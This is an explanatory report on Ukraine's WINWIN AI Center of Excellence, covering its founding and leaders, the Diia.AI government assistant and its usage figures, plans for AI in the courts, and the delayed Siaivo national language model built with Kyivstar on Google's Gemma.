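# Ukraine's WINWIN AI Center of Excellence and its defence mandate

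## How the Center was founded, funded and led

The WINWIN AI Center of Excellence is the unit of Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation that builds AI products for the state. The ministry launched it in early February 2025 and assigned it work in public services and defence. The Center operates as an incubator. Its staff gather requests for better services and procedures, develop tools with private companies, test them and put the successful ones into use. The two founding leaders left in spring 2026 for a new AI center at the Ministry of Defence. Roman Kyslyi, a specialist in Ukrainian language models, took over in May 2026.

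### The ministry and its innovation strategy

The Center's parent ministry, known in Ukraine as Mintsyfra, has been moving state services and registers online since 2019, most visibly through Diia, the state's app and web portal for digital documents and public services. The ministry developed around one politician, Mykhailo Fedorov. Економічна правда's *Кінець епохи Мінцифри*, a newspaper analysis from July 2026, attributes much of the ministry's influence to Fedorov's political weight and his direct line to President Volodymyr Zelensky. The Center had Fedorov's backing when it started, but he moved to another ministry within a year.

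Much of the Center's work uses large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models produce text one token, or word fragment, at a time, choosing each according to patterns in their training text, most of which is in English. Kyslyi told Шевченко (2026), in *Від цього залежить наше майбутнє*, that a model trained on too little text in a language builds words from fragments and produces the stilted phrasing that readers have learnt to spot. There is also far more Russian than Ukrainian text online, so Kyslyi expects that more good Ukrainian data would reduce the share of Russian propaganda in what models learn.

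This is one part of what Ukrainian officials call AI sovereignty, or sovereign AI, meaning AI whose models, data and computing the state can control itself. The Ministry of Digital Transformation (Mintsyfra)'s draft AI strategy, *Стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту в Україні на період до 2030 року*, aims for the ability to deploy, adapt and manage AI systems according to national priorities and security needs. The ministry does not take sovereignty to mean complete self-sufficiency, and the strategy still includes foreign and open-source technology.

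The Center takes its name from WINWIN, Ukraine's strategy for digital innovation to 2030, which the Cabinet of Ministers approved by order No. 1351-р on 31 December 2024. Shostal (2025) reported Fedorov's announcement of the strategy in mid-January, in *Course on Innovation*. The government chose fourteen priority fields, which dev.ua's *The government has approved a strategy for digital innovation development until 2030* lists in full. They include semiconductors, space, and defence, medical, educational, agricultural and government technology. AI is a field of its own, with three lines of work: Ukrainian-language AI, systems that use data to support decisions, and adoption in the other priority industries.

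Each field is supposed to get a center of excellence. Valeria Ionan, then a deputy minister at Mintsyfra, said at the AI center's launch that such centers would study innovations, run pilot projects in Ukraine, and attract investors and partners. The AI center was the first. Its legal basis is item 68 of the WINWIN operational plan for 2025–2027, which calls for an international competence center to analyse the best AI solutions and introduce them in the state. A center for educational technology followed, on which Mintsyfra worked with the Ministry of Education and Science and partners including UNICEF and Google for Education, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Launches the WINWIN EdTech Center of Excellence*.

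### What the ministry promised at the launch

Mintsyfra had presented the Center in Kyiv by 4 February 2025, when Danshyna (2025) reported on it in *The Ministry of Digital Transformation has created an artificial intelligence unit*. At the presentation, Fedorov set a national target for Ukraine to be among the top three countries in the world for integrating and implementing AI by 2030. The British consultancy Oxford Insights ranked Ukraine 41st in its 2025 index of government readiness for AI, up from 54th in 2024, according to Mintsyfra's draft strategy. The index covers the whole government, so the rise of thirteen places during the Center's first year cannot be attributed to the Center alone.

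The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine (Mintsyfra) announced five areas of work for the Center in its launch notice, *Launch of WINWIN AI Center of Excellence*. The ministry's site for the Center, *WINWIN AI Center of Excellence*, now lists six goals. The areas and goals correspond as follows.

| Areas of work at the launch | Goals on the Center's site |
|---|---|
| AI products for the public sector and defence | Transform public administration through AI products; separately, integrate AI into defence |
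| AI in science | Encourage AI in science and research |
| Educational opportunities for AI specialists and citizens | Foster a professional AI community and wider adoption in society |
| Support for startups and smaller businesses that adopt AI | Make Ukrainian businesses more competitive through AI |
| Cooperation with large international technology companies | No separate goal |
| No separate area | Build AI sovereignty through a national language model and the state's own technical infrastructure |

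The Center's goals now include a separate line on defence, with the stated purpose "to secure Ukraine's victory on the battlefield and in cyberspace". Sovereignty is now among the goals too, whereas in February 2025 it appeared only among the targets for the year. The goals no longer mention big technology companies, although Mintsyfra still lists them on the same site among the Center's key stakeholders.

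The targets for 2025 were more concrete than the areas of work. For public services, Mintsyfra wanted a procedure for developing pilots, an AI incubator, sixteen pilots and at least three launched products. Half of the pilots were to become minimum viable products, first versions with just enough functions for people to try them. (English versions of the notice describe the sixteen pilots in the past tense, but they appear in a list of goals, and the OECD's database of AI policies records that work on sixteen prototypes began during the first year.) The sovereignty targets were technical infrastructure, a language model for public services and a technology strategy for bringing AI into Diia, Mriia (an education app) and a legal tool with the working name AI Legal. The notice had a single line on defence, with the remark that "the goal is not public".

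The plan involved companies from the start. In the official English announcement, Digital State UA's *WINWIN AI Center of Excellence launched in Ukraine*, Mintsyfra described a team that would collect requests and then build solutions with businesses. Danylo Tsvok, the Center's first head, later said in a podcast, which the ministry wrote up as *AI agents, WIN-WIN partnerships and a homegrown LLM*, that the government gains expertise and advanced technology and business gains an opportunity in return. The Center's site offers companies new uses for their products, tested by the state and by millions of Ukrainians.

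### Organisation, legal status and money

The Center has a chief executive, a chief technology officer and an internal research and development team, and the site lists the ministry's AI unit as a fourth component. Both executives also held ministry posts from the first day. dev.ua's *The newly created AI Center of Excellence* reported that Tsvok, the chief executive, was also the ministry's Chief AI Officer, and that Dmytro Ovcharenko, the chief technology officer, held the matching AI post there.

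The two men arrived planning to make their first hires in the first quarter of 2025. They wanted Python developers, data scientists, computer-vision specialists and engineers who keep machine-learning systems running. Danshyna reported plans for one department for generative AI and language models and another for computer vision. Tsvok also planned to recruit people for grants, international partnerships and fundraising, which suggests that the founders did not expect to rely on the state budget alone.

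It is not known how far they got with the hiring. No public document gives the Center's legal form, headcount or budget. Danshyna called it a separate unit of the ministry, and the OECD's entry, *AI Centre of Excellence under the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine* (2025), lists the ministry as the responsible organisation. These descriptions and the double job titles suggest that the Center is a team inside Mintsyfra rather than an independent agency, but they do not prove it. The draft AI strategy does not settle the matter, although in it Mintsyfra names itself and the Center as the main coordinators of the first phase of AI governance, from 2026 to 2028. The draft's only funding provision is a general clause under which each responsible body pays from its existing appropriations and any other lawful source. Without a budget or staff figure, outsiders cannot compare the Center's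 output with its cost.

The roles of the Center's foreign supporters are better documented. The UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and the consulting and accounting firm Deloitte UK both helped develop the concept of the Center. The launch notice gives no sum for either contribution. Britain's ambassador, Martin Harris, welcomed the launch and linked it to the hundred-year partnership agreement that the two countries had signed that January.

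A different British programme, UK DIGIT ("Digitalization for Growth, Integrity, and Transparency"), paid for the Center's website. The Eurasia Foundation, an American non-profit, runs the programme with money from the UK's development budget. The foundation's logo appears on the site under "Partners", but the credit at the foot of the page covers only the website, not the founding of the Center.

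American aid was less direct. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) supported the drafting of the WINWIN strategy through a cybersecurity project and was Mintsyfra's largest donor. Danshyna, citing Forbes Ukraine, put its support at no less than $40.5 million, nearly four times the European Union's. USAID was already under threat of closure in the week the Center launched. Neither the launch notice nor the site names it as a backer of the Center, so the threat was to the wider ministry rather than to the Center directly.

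### From Tsvok and Ovcharenko to Kyslyi

Tsvok came from innovation management. He holds a doctorate in economics and had coordinated AI work in corporate research and development and worked in state bodies. He had also headed a network of technology and innovation support centers and been deputy director for innovation at a national intellectual-property institution, according to his conference biography, IT Arena's *Danylo Tsvok* (2025). Ovcharenko was an engineer with more than 17 years in software development. He had directed the generative-AI practice at SoftServe, a large IT company with Ukrainian roots, and had set up centers of excellence before.

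Tsvok and Ovcharenko left the Center together. At the end of March 2026 the Ministry of Defence announced that Tsvok would be chief executive of its new Defense AI Center "A1" and Ovcharenko its chief technology officer. dev.ua's *Danylo Tsvek headed the Defense AI Center "A1"* credited Tsvok with leading the launch of Diia.AI (the assistant inside Diia), the national language model and the AI strategy, and Ovcharenko with launching the AI Factory, the state's computing infrastructure for AI. The Center therefore lost the people in charge of nearly all its large projects at once, before the language model was finished.

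By 1 April, Mintsyfra was advertising for a Chief AI Officer to lead the Center. dev.ua's *The Ministry of Digital Affairs is looking for a Chief AI Officer* listed the requirements as experience running AI projects, deep technical knowledge, executive leadership ability, and advanced English and Ukrainian. Experience in government or at a big technology company was an advantage but not required. The acting minister, Oleksandr Borniakov, described the job as taking Ukraine "from a Digital State to an Agentic State". The draft AI strategy defines an agentic state as a model of government in which AI systems take over complex routine administrative tasks so that officials can concentrate on strategy, decisions and political responsibility.

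Six weeks later, in mid-May 2026, the ministry announced Kyslyi's appointment. He graduated from the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute, where he also earned a doctorate in engineering and lectures on system design, and he has worked for Deloitte and the payments company Visa. His research was unpaid. Kyslyi told Shevchenko that he did it in the evenings after his main job, like most people in the field, and that for several years he had helped organise UNLP, a conference on the computer processing of Ukrainian. The Center let him combine his research with his main job, on a product whose users, as he put it, are all Ukrainians. He credited his predecessors with starting the national language model.

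His appointment also shifted the Center's profile from management towards language technology, and his programme reflects it. dev.ua's *The Ministry of Digital Affairs has appointed Chief AI Officer* gave four directions:

- turning Diia.AI into a single point of contact with the state, with voice and with services that it offers unprompted;
- using AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) inside the ministry's own procedures;
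- launching the national language model and the AI Factory;
- building partnerships with technology companies and other governments, and helping Ukrainian AI startups to grow.

In the interview, Kyslyi added open data because he thinks small open models give good answers once they have the right sources. Defence remains the second goal on the Center's site, but it is not among the four directions, or among the tasks his university listed when it congratulated him. Neither account names a replacement for Ovcharenko as chief technology officer.

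### Three ministers in seven months

Fedorov, who launched the Center as deputy prime minister and minister of digital transformation, became minister of defence in January 2026. His deputy, Borniakov, took over Mintsyfra as acting minister. People in the ministry and in politics expected parliament to confirm him once there were enough votes, but there never were. Економічна правда blamed a sustained campaign of criticism, first of Borniakov and then of Fedorov, over issues including particular digital systems and the gambling market. The Center changed its leader while Borniakov was acting minister.

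On 16 July 2026 parliament approved a new government under Serhii Koretskyi, with Oksana Ferchuk as minister of digital transformation. Fedorov was dismissed as defence minister in the same reshuffle, and *Ukraine Cabinet Crisis Live* (Chiu, 2026) reported his dismissal as a surprise. Ferchuk is the first head of Mintsyfra from outside the original team. She worked in telecoms, pay television and delivery companies, and from 2022 advised a defence minister on digital and logistics projects. She was deputy defence minister for digital transformation for the year before her appointment, partly under Fedorov, so she knew the ministry the Center's founders had joined.

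On 6 August parliament's committee on digital transformation resolved to ask Koretskyi why she had been appointed without the committee first considering her candidacy. According to ForUA's *У Раді поставили під сумнів процедуру призначення міністра цифрової трансформації* (2026), members also wanted to hear her present her programme in person and worried, among other things, about whether defence-technology projects would continue. Only three of the committee's eight members had voted for the new government.

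Kyslyi kept his post through the change. In October 2026 the Ministry of Digital Transformation's AI portal, *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine*, listed Ferchuk as minister and Kyslyi as the Center's Chief AI Officer. It listed Borniakov in a new role, as chair of the supervisory board of Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster.

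## The Center's tools for government services and civil servants

The Center's incubator handles officials' requests in three steps: a prototype built with a company, testing, and a live service. Digital State UA published these steps at the launch but gave no criteria for moving from one to the next. The Center has also built an internal platform, "I Have an Idea", whose AI assistant collects proposals and involves the people they affect.

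In late 2025 the Center also sought ideas from outside government through a three-week contest for new Diia services, run with EPAM Ukraine, the local arm of a large software company. According to Mintsyfra's *Which AI services will appear in Diia* (2025), the contest drew 270 applicants, ten teams reached the final, and three winners shared $8,000 and received mentoring from EPAM. First place went to a plan to put the translation and notarisation of personal documents entirely online. The runners-up built a service for reporting illegal parking with a photo and a location, and a tool that writes contracts. Tsvok said the winning ideas had "every chance" of becoming Diia services, but Diia.AI offered none of them when it reached the phone app five months later.

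Of the sixteen prototypes begun in the first year, the Center expected "several" to go further, according to the OECD's entry on the Center, which Ukraine's own contact point supplied. The entry gives no final count. The Center's site is more useful here. In April 2026 it listed ten tools:

| Tool | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Diia.AI on the Diia portal | Answers questions and completes some services | Done |
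| Nadiia | Answers questions and guides people through Diia services | Done |
| Natalka | Handles communication with partners that connect services to Diia | Done |
| Registry assistant | Automates record-keeping in state registers | Done |
| Legislative drafting tool | Drafts documents | Pilot |
| HR assistant | Writes job requirements and assesses CVs | Pilot |
| "I Have an Idea" | Collects proposals | Pilot |
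| European integration tool | Analyses documents and spreadsheets | In development |
| OKR assistant | Helps staff set objectives and measurable results | In development |
| Diia.Education tools | Add AI to the state's learning platform | In development |

With four finished tools, the Center appears to have met its target of three launched products. It is not known whether the planned half of the prototypes became minimum viable products, and some of the ten tools may not come from the original sixteen. Diia.AI is labelled "done" even though it was still in open beta testing in May 2026.

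### How Diia.AI handles a request

Fedorov's team showed Diia.AI to Zelensky on 1 September 2025, according to the President of Ukraine's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation Team Presented New Digital Service Projects* (2025). Fedorov announced the public beta the same day, as UNITED24 Media reported in *Ukraine Launches World's First AI Assistant for Government Services via Diia*. The ministry calls it the world's first national AI agent because it can complete a service inside the chat as well as explain one. At launch, it could complete only one service, the income certificate.

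When a citizen types "I need an income certificate" into the chat on the Diia portal, a filter checks the message for harmful or suspicious content. Google's language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then uses the wording and context to identify the service the person wants. In *Diia.AI*, Fedorov described a hybrid system in which the model runs in Google's cloud while data from state registers stays on local servers inside Diia's protected perimeter. Borniakov later said that intermediary software encodes personal data before it reaches the model and decodes the reply, as dev.ua reported in *People just sat there and attacked us*. The agent fills in the application, and the certificate arrives in the citizen's account on the portal. Fedorov said the citizen then receives an email notification, whereas Mintsyfra's first-year report, *A year of AI-driven transformation* (2026), says the document itself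 is also sent by email.

For most other services, Diia.AI only explains what to do. If someone writes that their home has been damaged, it suggests the eRestoration programme and explains how to submit photos and send an application to the commission. It can also show people their insurance record or details of their sole proprietorship. Mintsyfra said in *Uniting with Global Tech Leaders for AI Development* (October 2025) that Diia.AI could explain more than 200 services. Tsvok gave a lower figure, more than 150, in March 2026.

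Ovcharenko regarded the Diia phone app as the hardest step. In an interview that Mintsyfra summarised in *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app* (2025), he said the portal had 6 million users a year and the app more than 22 million. The portal assistant was already on course for 300,000 requests a month, twice what the team had expected. Twenty services accounted for 70% of all requests in Diia, so he planned to begin with the ten most popular.

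The launch coverage in *AI assistant launched on Diia portal* promised five more services "in the near future", but when Diia.AI reached the app on 14 May 2026, more than eight months later, it brought only three: a residence certificate for an adult, one for a child, and traffic fines. The fines service is only partly automatic. According to Mintsyfra's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026), the agent sends a notice of the fine with a payment link, and the driver still has to pay.

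Diia.AI gained a voice feature on the portal on 15 July 2026, using speech technology from ElevenLabs. A user presses a button and speaks, and Diia.AI replies aloud and in text. Mintsyfra presented the feature in *Just say your request* (2026) as a way to help people who find it hard to type or to read from a screen. It offers the same services as the written chat. The ministry plans to bring voice to the app by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026).

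### How far the "agentic state" has come

In the agentic state that Mintsyfra wants to build, AI would also offer services before anyone asks. Tsvok gave an example in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026). Someone writes "I've had a baby", and the agent lists the paperwork and offers to apply for a package of baby supplies. The citizen still has to write first in that example, but in Ferchuk's version, Diia would use the registers to identify people who are students, say, or belong to a group entitled to benefits, and would offer them the matching programmes unprompted. She expected the first such service by the end of 2026, according to InternetUA's *"Дія" почне сама пропонувати потрібні державні послуги для громадян* (2026). The closest existing service is the notices about traffic fines.

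Mintsyfra's guidelines are more restrained than its announcements. *Від ШІ-асистентів до ШІ-агентів*, published in April 2026, ranks AI systems by autonomy from level 0 to level V and puts Diia.AI at level III. A system at that level acts within set rules while a person monitors it and steps in when something unusual or risky happens. Fedorov had written of agents that make their own plans and carry out every stage of a task, which is closer to level IV.

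### Drafting, recruitment and the courts

Mintsyfra gives two times for document work, which seem to describe different tasks. The first-year report gives 72 hours for reviewing documents. Razomua's *Million in a Week* (2026) specified that lawyers were using AI to check draft regulations, a job that used to take several weeks. The Center's site gives 96 hours for drafting documents with the tool that was still a pilot in April 2026. The ministry has not published the number of documents behind either figure or how often lawyers had to correct the results.

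The European integration tool is meant to help Ukraine align its law with the EU's, which it must do to become a member. The ministry wants AI to analyse 30,000 EU legal acts, a task it says would take lawyers decades. It is unclear whether the tool is finished. The Center's site listed it as in development in April 2026, but the OECD's entry includes it among the solutions the Center developed within a year.

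Mintsyfra reported that AI tools had cut hiring time by 45% and that a 3D avatar now helps new staff settle in. The percentage is hard to interpret without the number of hires or the original hiring time. It also does not show whether the HR assistant, which assesses CVs, picks good candidates. The Cabinet has also allowed the use of AI on the web platform of the state's administrative service centres, dev.ua reported in *Artificial intelligence will speed up the work of ASCs*.

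The most contested use of AI is in the courts. The ministry's draft Cabinet resolution on electronic justice (2026) provides for a two-year pilot in certain administrative-offence cases, including drink-driving, coordinated by Mintsyfra. Citizens would take part by consent and apply through Diia. The police would supply anonymised records from 2022 to 2024 to tune the system. Supreme Court judge Yan Bernaziuk explained in June 2026 that AI would automatically draft a ruling if the accused did not object. *Чого чекати від ШІ у правосудді* (Закон і Бізнес, 2026) reported that he saw unresolved questions about the constitution, privacy and invented facts, but was sure that a judge would still make the final decision.

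An alternative draft from July 2026, which appeared in Constitutionalist's *On the Implementation of an Experimental Project* (2026), would limit AI to an auxiliary role in the technical processing of case materials. It would also require the State Judicial Administration and the High Council of Justice to agree to the proposal. Speakers at a conference on AI in justice that November similarly argued that AI may search case law and analyse documents but must not weigh evidence, supply the reasoning or decide the outcome, according to Закон і Бізнес's *У ВС нагадали, що судді не можуть перекласти на ШІ* (2026). By then, courts had already received AI-written claims and appeals that cited nonexistent case law.

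There is no sign that the government has adopted either draft, but Mintsyfra has gone ahead with preparations. In March 2026 it announced in *Artificial Intelligence in courts and Diia* (2026) work with the Polish data-centre company Beyond.pl on models that would help draft court decisions.

### What the usage figures count

The figures for Diia.AI users in February 2026 (200,000) and November 2026 (3.7 million) are not comparable. The first covers only the portal, from the launch in September 2025. The second comes from a column by the minister, Ferchuk's *Створюємо технологічне майбутнє під час війни* (2026), and covers about three months after the assistant reached the much busier app.

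| Reported | People | Other counts | Where and when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 35,000+ | 1,000+ documents | Portal, since launch | Digital State UA |
| March 2026 | 200,000+ | 6,000+ certificates | Portal, since launch | RBC-Ukraine |
| May 2026 | 1 million | None | About a week after the app launch | Razomua |
| June 2026 | 350,000+ | 2 million messages | Portal, since launch | EconoTimes |
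| Mid-2026 | 3 million | None | App, first month | EconoTimes |
| November 2026 | 3.7 million "helped" | None | About three months | Ferchuk |

Ferchuk did not define "helped". If she counted each person once, 3.7 million is about 15% of Diia's 24 million users. The figure is also not much higher than the app's total for its first month. If the ministry counted the same way both times, many people may have tried the assistant once out of curiosity.

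The number of documents issued is a better measure of an agent that is supposed to complete services. In both autumn 2025 and March 2026, Diia.AI had issued only about three documents for every hundred users. Most people must have come to ask questions or to try to break it. Borniakov said that a very large share of requests were attempts to trick the system, and that the team had to add another layer of protection. The dev.ua report of his remarks gives 350,000 as the number of documents issued, but this is almost certainly the number of users, since it would otherwise mean a nearly sixtyfold jump in documents in two months.

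Another often-quoted figure, that AI resolves more than 90% of enquiries, refers to the separate consultant in Diia's support service. Babel's *More than half of the requests in "Diia" are already processed* described its early version as a ChatGPT-based tool that handled 52% of requests in its first month. The percentage measures how many conversations needed no human operator, not how many answers were correct. The first-year report says the consultant helped more than 1 million Ukrainians, while UNN's *AI consultant processed 90% of requests in Diia without operator involvement* reports a million dialogues and Razomua reports almost 900,000 individual users. Denys Korovin, the Center's product manager, said that customer satisfaction had not fallen and that no operator had lost a job. In *AI as a Product*, he described how former operators now train the AI.

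All of these figures come from the ministry or its staff. No outside body has published a measurement of the tools' accuracy, error rates or savings.

### Personal data, wrong answers and responsibility

European partners and security experts feared that Ukrainians' personal data would end up in a foreign company's language model. Mintsyfra responds in *Ukrainian cyber resilience in focus* (2026) that Gemini processes requests without storing user data. The ministry has also said that no personal data goes to Gemini at all. Borniakov gives a slightly different account, in which encoded personal data does go to the model. The two statements are consistent only if encoded data no longer counts as personal.

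No independent body can check official assurances about security. The European Commission found that Ukraine had made no progress on data protection, and EMPR's *Ukraine Made No Progress on Personal Data Protection Despite EU Requirements* argued that the public cannot test these assurances without an independent supervisory body. The Center for Civil Liberties' *Protecting personal data, information, and communication privacy* criticised unclear legal limits on privacy under martial law. Both publications discuss the state's handling of data in general, and neither examines Diia.AI.

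The developers admit that the assistant can give wrong answers. Fedorov acknowledged that identical questions can get different replies, and Fwdays' *Houston, We Have a Hallucination*, a conference talk on building the assistant, listed unpredictable hallucinations (false statements that sound convincing) among the problems. The team's main defence is retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and passes them to the model along with the question. Users can also rate each reply, but this is a weak check because someone who gets a plausible but wrong answer about a benefit may well mark it as helpful.

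The use of Gemini and ChatGPT also fits poorly with the ministry's goal of sovereign AI. Diia.AI started on cloud resources that Google provided as a grant, according to Kompyuternoe Obozrenie's *Google допомагає Мінцифрі інтегрувати штучний інтелект у державні сервіси* (2026). The ministry plans to reduce this dependence by moving part of the load to its own servers and training a model for Diia, but the rest of the load would stay with outside cloud providers.

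Responsibility for an agent's mistakes is the least settled issue. Razomua pointed out in May 2026 that a faulty certificate could have legal consequences for its recipient, yet the ministry had published neither an error rate nor a way to appeal. The April guidelines recognise blurred responsibility as a risk at level IV, one level above Diia.AI, but they are recommendations and give citizens no right of appeal. Mintsyfra long preferred to prepare companies before legislating. Kyiv Independent's *What every government can learn from Ukraine's AI-powered public services* presented the ministry's view that this approach was compatible with human rights. By June 2026, however, the ministry was drafting a full AI law in line with EU rules, according to Судово-юридична газета's *Україна планує інтегрувати ШІ в державні органи до 2030 року* (2026).

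## The national language model, computing infrastructure and AI strategy

Mintsyfra does not want Diia.AI to depend on Gemini permanently. It is developing a national language model with Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, and building a state computing facility called AI Factory with the American chipmaker NVIDIA. Both projects are late. In early December 2026, the language model had no public version and there was no sign that AI Factory was running. The national AI strategy that would cover both was still a draft.

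### Why the ministry wants sovereign AI

Kyslyi's main reason is control over data. He told Шевченко in June 2026 that personal and all other data should stay in Ukraine, and he considered this more important than matching the answers of the best foreign models. Kyivstar and the Center had already promised to store and process sensitive national data inside the country, and future uses include government and healthcare, according to Total Telecom's *Kyivstar Google to build sovereign Ukrainian LLM*.

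He also wants models to write better Ukrainian and to absorb less Russian propaganda. Ukrainian used to count as a "low-resource" language, one with few good datasets, but Kyslyi thinks volunteers' work is now moving it into the middle category. He said a national model would help reduce AI's stock phrases but not eliminate them.

A month later Kyslyi put more weight on the risk that a foreign supplier might cut Ukraine off. The American government had ordered Anthropic to restrict access to powerful models, and he said this confirmed that sovereignty was necessary. Marchandon and Lo Nostro (2026), in *Ukraine to pick AI models operated without provider control, official says*, reported that the ministry would favour models it can run on its own servers and limit the use of those that stay under the provider's control, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's main models. The country of origin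 does not matter to Kyslyi as long as the vendor lets Ukraine host the model. He called Gemini an "interim" solution.

After the full-scale invasion, Ukraine moved data to centres across Europe to protect it from Russian strikes, a Microsoft vice-president recalled at a conference in Gdańsk. *Ukraine plans domestic AI computing capacity with Kyivstar* (Lo Nostro and Marchandon, 2026) also quotes Kyivstar's chief executive, Oleksandr Komarov, who argued for domestic capacity, saying that the military was the biggest consumer of Ukrainian AI and could not run its computing "somewhere outside". Data kept in Ukraine is less vulnerable to a foreign provider's decisions but more vulnerable to missiles. Which risk is greater depends on the data, so a single rule for all state systems would be hard to defend.

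Шоломко (2026), an adviser to the head of the public broadcaster Suspilne, argued for such a division in *Суверенність без ізоляції*. He proposed broad access to the world's best technology, with sovereign systems where national security, strategic interests or critical data require control. This is close to the ministry's position, since its draft strategy does not aim for self-sufficiency either.

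### Adapting an open model from Google

Mintsyfra and Kyivstar signed a memorandum on the national language model in June 2025. Kyivstar took on engineering, hiring and costs, while the ministry coordinates experts, prepares training data and sets the ethical framework. Digital State's *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model* reported that Kyivstar would hand the finished model to the state and that the project was using no public money at that stage.

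The partners planned from the start to adapt an existing model, and they started from Gemma, a family of models that Google lets others download and modify. Gemma has already learnt grammar, facts and some reasoning from a vast body of text, so the team can use its computing power to teach it what is missing. Tsvok said they chose Gemma because it already handled Ukrainian well and was easy to control during training, according to Odessa Journal's *A Ukrainian LLM will be trained using Google's Gemma model*. The ministry also compared models from the French company Mistral and OpenAI's open model, GPT-OSS. Kyslyi said that on many of the tests, Gemma and Mistral matched models available only through a provider.

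The adaptation has three main parts:

- **Tokeniser.** This component cuts text into tokens. If it splits Ukrainian words into many small pieces, the model needs more steps to read or write the same sentence. UkrINTEI's *УКРАЇНСЬКА LLM НА ОСНОВІ GEMMA ВІД GOOGLE* gives fewer errors and lower computing costs as the reasons for improving it.
- **Further pre-training.** The model continues to predict the next token, now on Ukrainian texts that experts have collected.
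- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The team trains it on examples of good answers, so that it responds to requests instead of merely continuing a text.

Kyivstar began with a trial model of 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Its main purpose was to rehearse training, testing and evaluation before the team paid for a larger model, according to Andrii Zhelezniak, who leads the introduction of analytical solutions at the company (Пилипів, 2026, *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком*). The trial model is therefore weak evidence of how good the final one will be.

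Reports differ on which model the larger one will be based on. Волошин (2026), in *Україна будує власний «цифровий мозок»*, reported that the team would skip an intermediate size and build a large model based on Gemma 4, which would require adapting the Ukrainian tokeniser again. Accounts from June and August 2026 still name Gemma 3. Most likely, the trial model used Gemma 3 and the large one will use Gemma 4.

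Волошин also reported that the team was training on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, rather than on NVIDIA's. Ukraine's sovereign model thus relies on an American company for both its base model, Gemma, and its training hardware. This is compatible with the ministry's definition of sovereignty if the state can run the finished model on its own machines, where Google cannot switch it off. But Ukraine would depend on Google again for each upgrade that needs a newer Gemma.

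### Data from archives, and tests by experts

The data have been harder to obtain than the model. Copyright or other legal protection covers many Ukrainian archives, academic works and state documents, and others exist only on paper. The team had to build a system to remove personal details, clean the texts and check the right to use them. By August 2026 it was collecting and verifying material from about 90 state bodies, research institutions, media and universities, according to InternetUA's *Від "Дії" до "Мрії"* (2026). The state archives alone had supplied more than 10 terabytes.

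That figure is a poor measure of the amount of usable text, because a scanned page takes up far more storage than the words on it. On 9 November the developers were still looking for volunteers to compare machine-read pages with the original scans. InternetUA's *Українців запрошують долучитися до навчання національної мовної моделі* (2026) listed the tasks, which included correcting errors, adding missed lines, marking handwriting and separating table cells that the software had merged. The work needs no technical background but is slow, and the public release was then less than three months away.

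The trial model went into closed beta testing in June 2026. Літвінова (2026) reported in *Україна отримає закон про ШІ і власну мовну модель* that four committees were assessing it, covering language, history, technical matters, and ethics and law. More than 70 specialists are taking part. They check the model's accuracy and knowledge of Ukrainian culture, and whether it invents facts, repeats disinformation or gives discriminatory answers. The developers also plan to compare it with foreign models in automatic tests. InternetUA called the trial successful but gave no scores.

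### A year of missed launch dates

Users of Diia chose the model's name, Siaivo ("radiance"), in a vote that ended in March 2026. Kavun ("watermelon") came fourth with 16,978 votes, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Siaivo*, and Kyivstar gave smartphones to the people who submitted the top three ideas. At the time, the ministry promised a public test within about two months, but it has since moved the date twice.

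| Date of the promise | What the partners promised |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | A first version by December 2025 |
| March 2026 | An open beta test in late spring 2026 |
| June 2026 | A finished model by mid-November 2026 |
| August 2026 | A test version by the end of December, open to the public in January 2027 |
| October 2026 | Public release of the model and its data in January 2027 |

Ferchuk set the August dates after meeting everyone involved in the launch, according to Економічна правда's *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM "Сяйво"*. NV's *Ukraine's Digital Transformation Ministry to build major AI data center* (2026) reports that she repeated the January date at an economic forum in Kyiv on 28 October. If the partners meet that date, Siaivo will arrive about thirteen months after the original deadline.

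Besides the data, Voloshyn blamed a shortage of people who had trained large language models before. Kyivstar hired engineers from neighbouring fields and taught them the work, which took months. The team also had to rebuild some of its training procedures because of the choice of TPUs. The first deadline had allowed only six months for all of this.

It is also unclear where people will use the model. InternetUA described Siaivo as a future basis for Diia.AI, for an assistant in the education app Mriia and for tools that analyse legislation. When asked whether the public would reach it through the Diia app or a separate interface, Ferchuk said she did not think it would be connected with Diia. Both accounts could be true if Siaivo first appears on its own site and later replaces Gemini inside Diia, but the ministry has given no date for that switch. The ministry plans to publish the basic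 model and the Ukrainian datasets openly, along with the technical means for companies and researchers to train the model further for their own products.

### Is a small national model good enough?

Kyslyi acknowledges that Kyivstar will find it hard to compete on the quality of answers with OpenAI and Anthropic, which spend billions on their models. He argues that a small open model such as Gemma 4 is good enough for most tasks if it has the right Ukrainian sources, which is also why he made open data a priority. For example, a model that can look up the current rules on a housing benefit does not need to have learned them in training.

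Independent tests support the objection with regard to command of Ukrainian. In November 2026, a blogger published a ranking in Компьютерное Обозрение's *Opus очолив рейтинг моделей за знанням української*, with Anthropic's Claude Opus in first place. The largest commercial models had also led that ranking at the start of the year, ahead of two models by Ukrainian developers.

The Center launched its own ranking of language models, the Ukrainian LLM Leaderboard, with researchers in August 2026. Yurii Paniv and Dmytro Chaplynskyi, of the Ukrainian Catholic University and the volunteer group lang-uk, designed the rules. Earlier rankings mostly tested models in English or used machine-translated questions, which hid Russian-influenced wording and literal translations. The new one tests translation, reading comprehension, logic, questions from Ukraine's school-leaving exams and following detailed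 instructions. InternetUA's *Мінцифри сформувало рейтинг ШІ за знанням української мови* (2026) named three early leaders: a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, the MamayLM series and Lapa, a model by Ukrainian developers.

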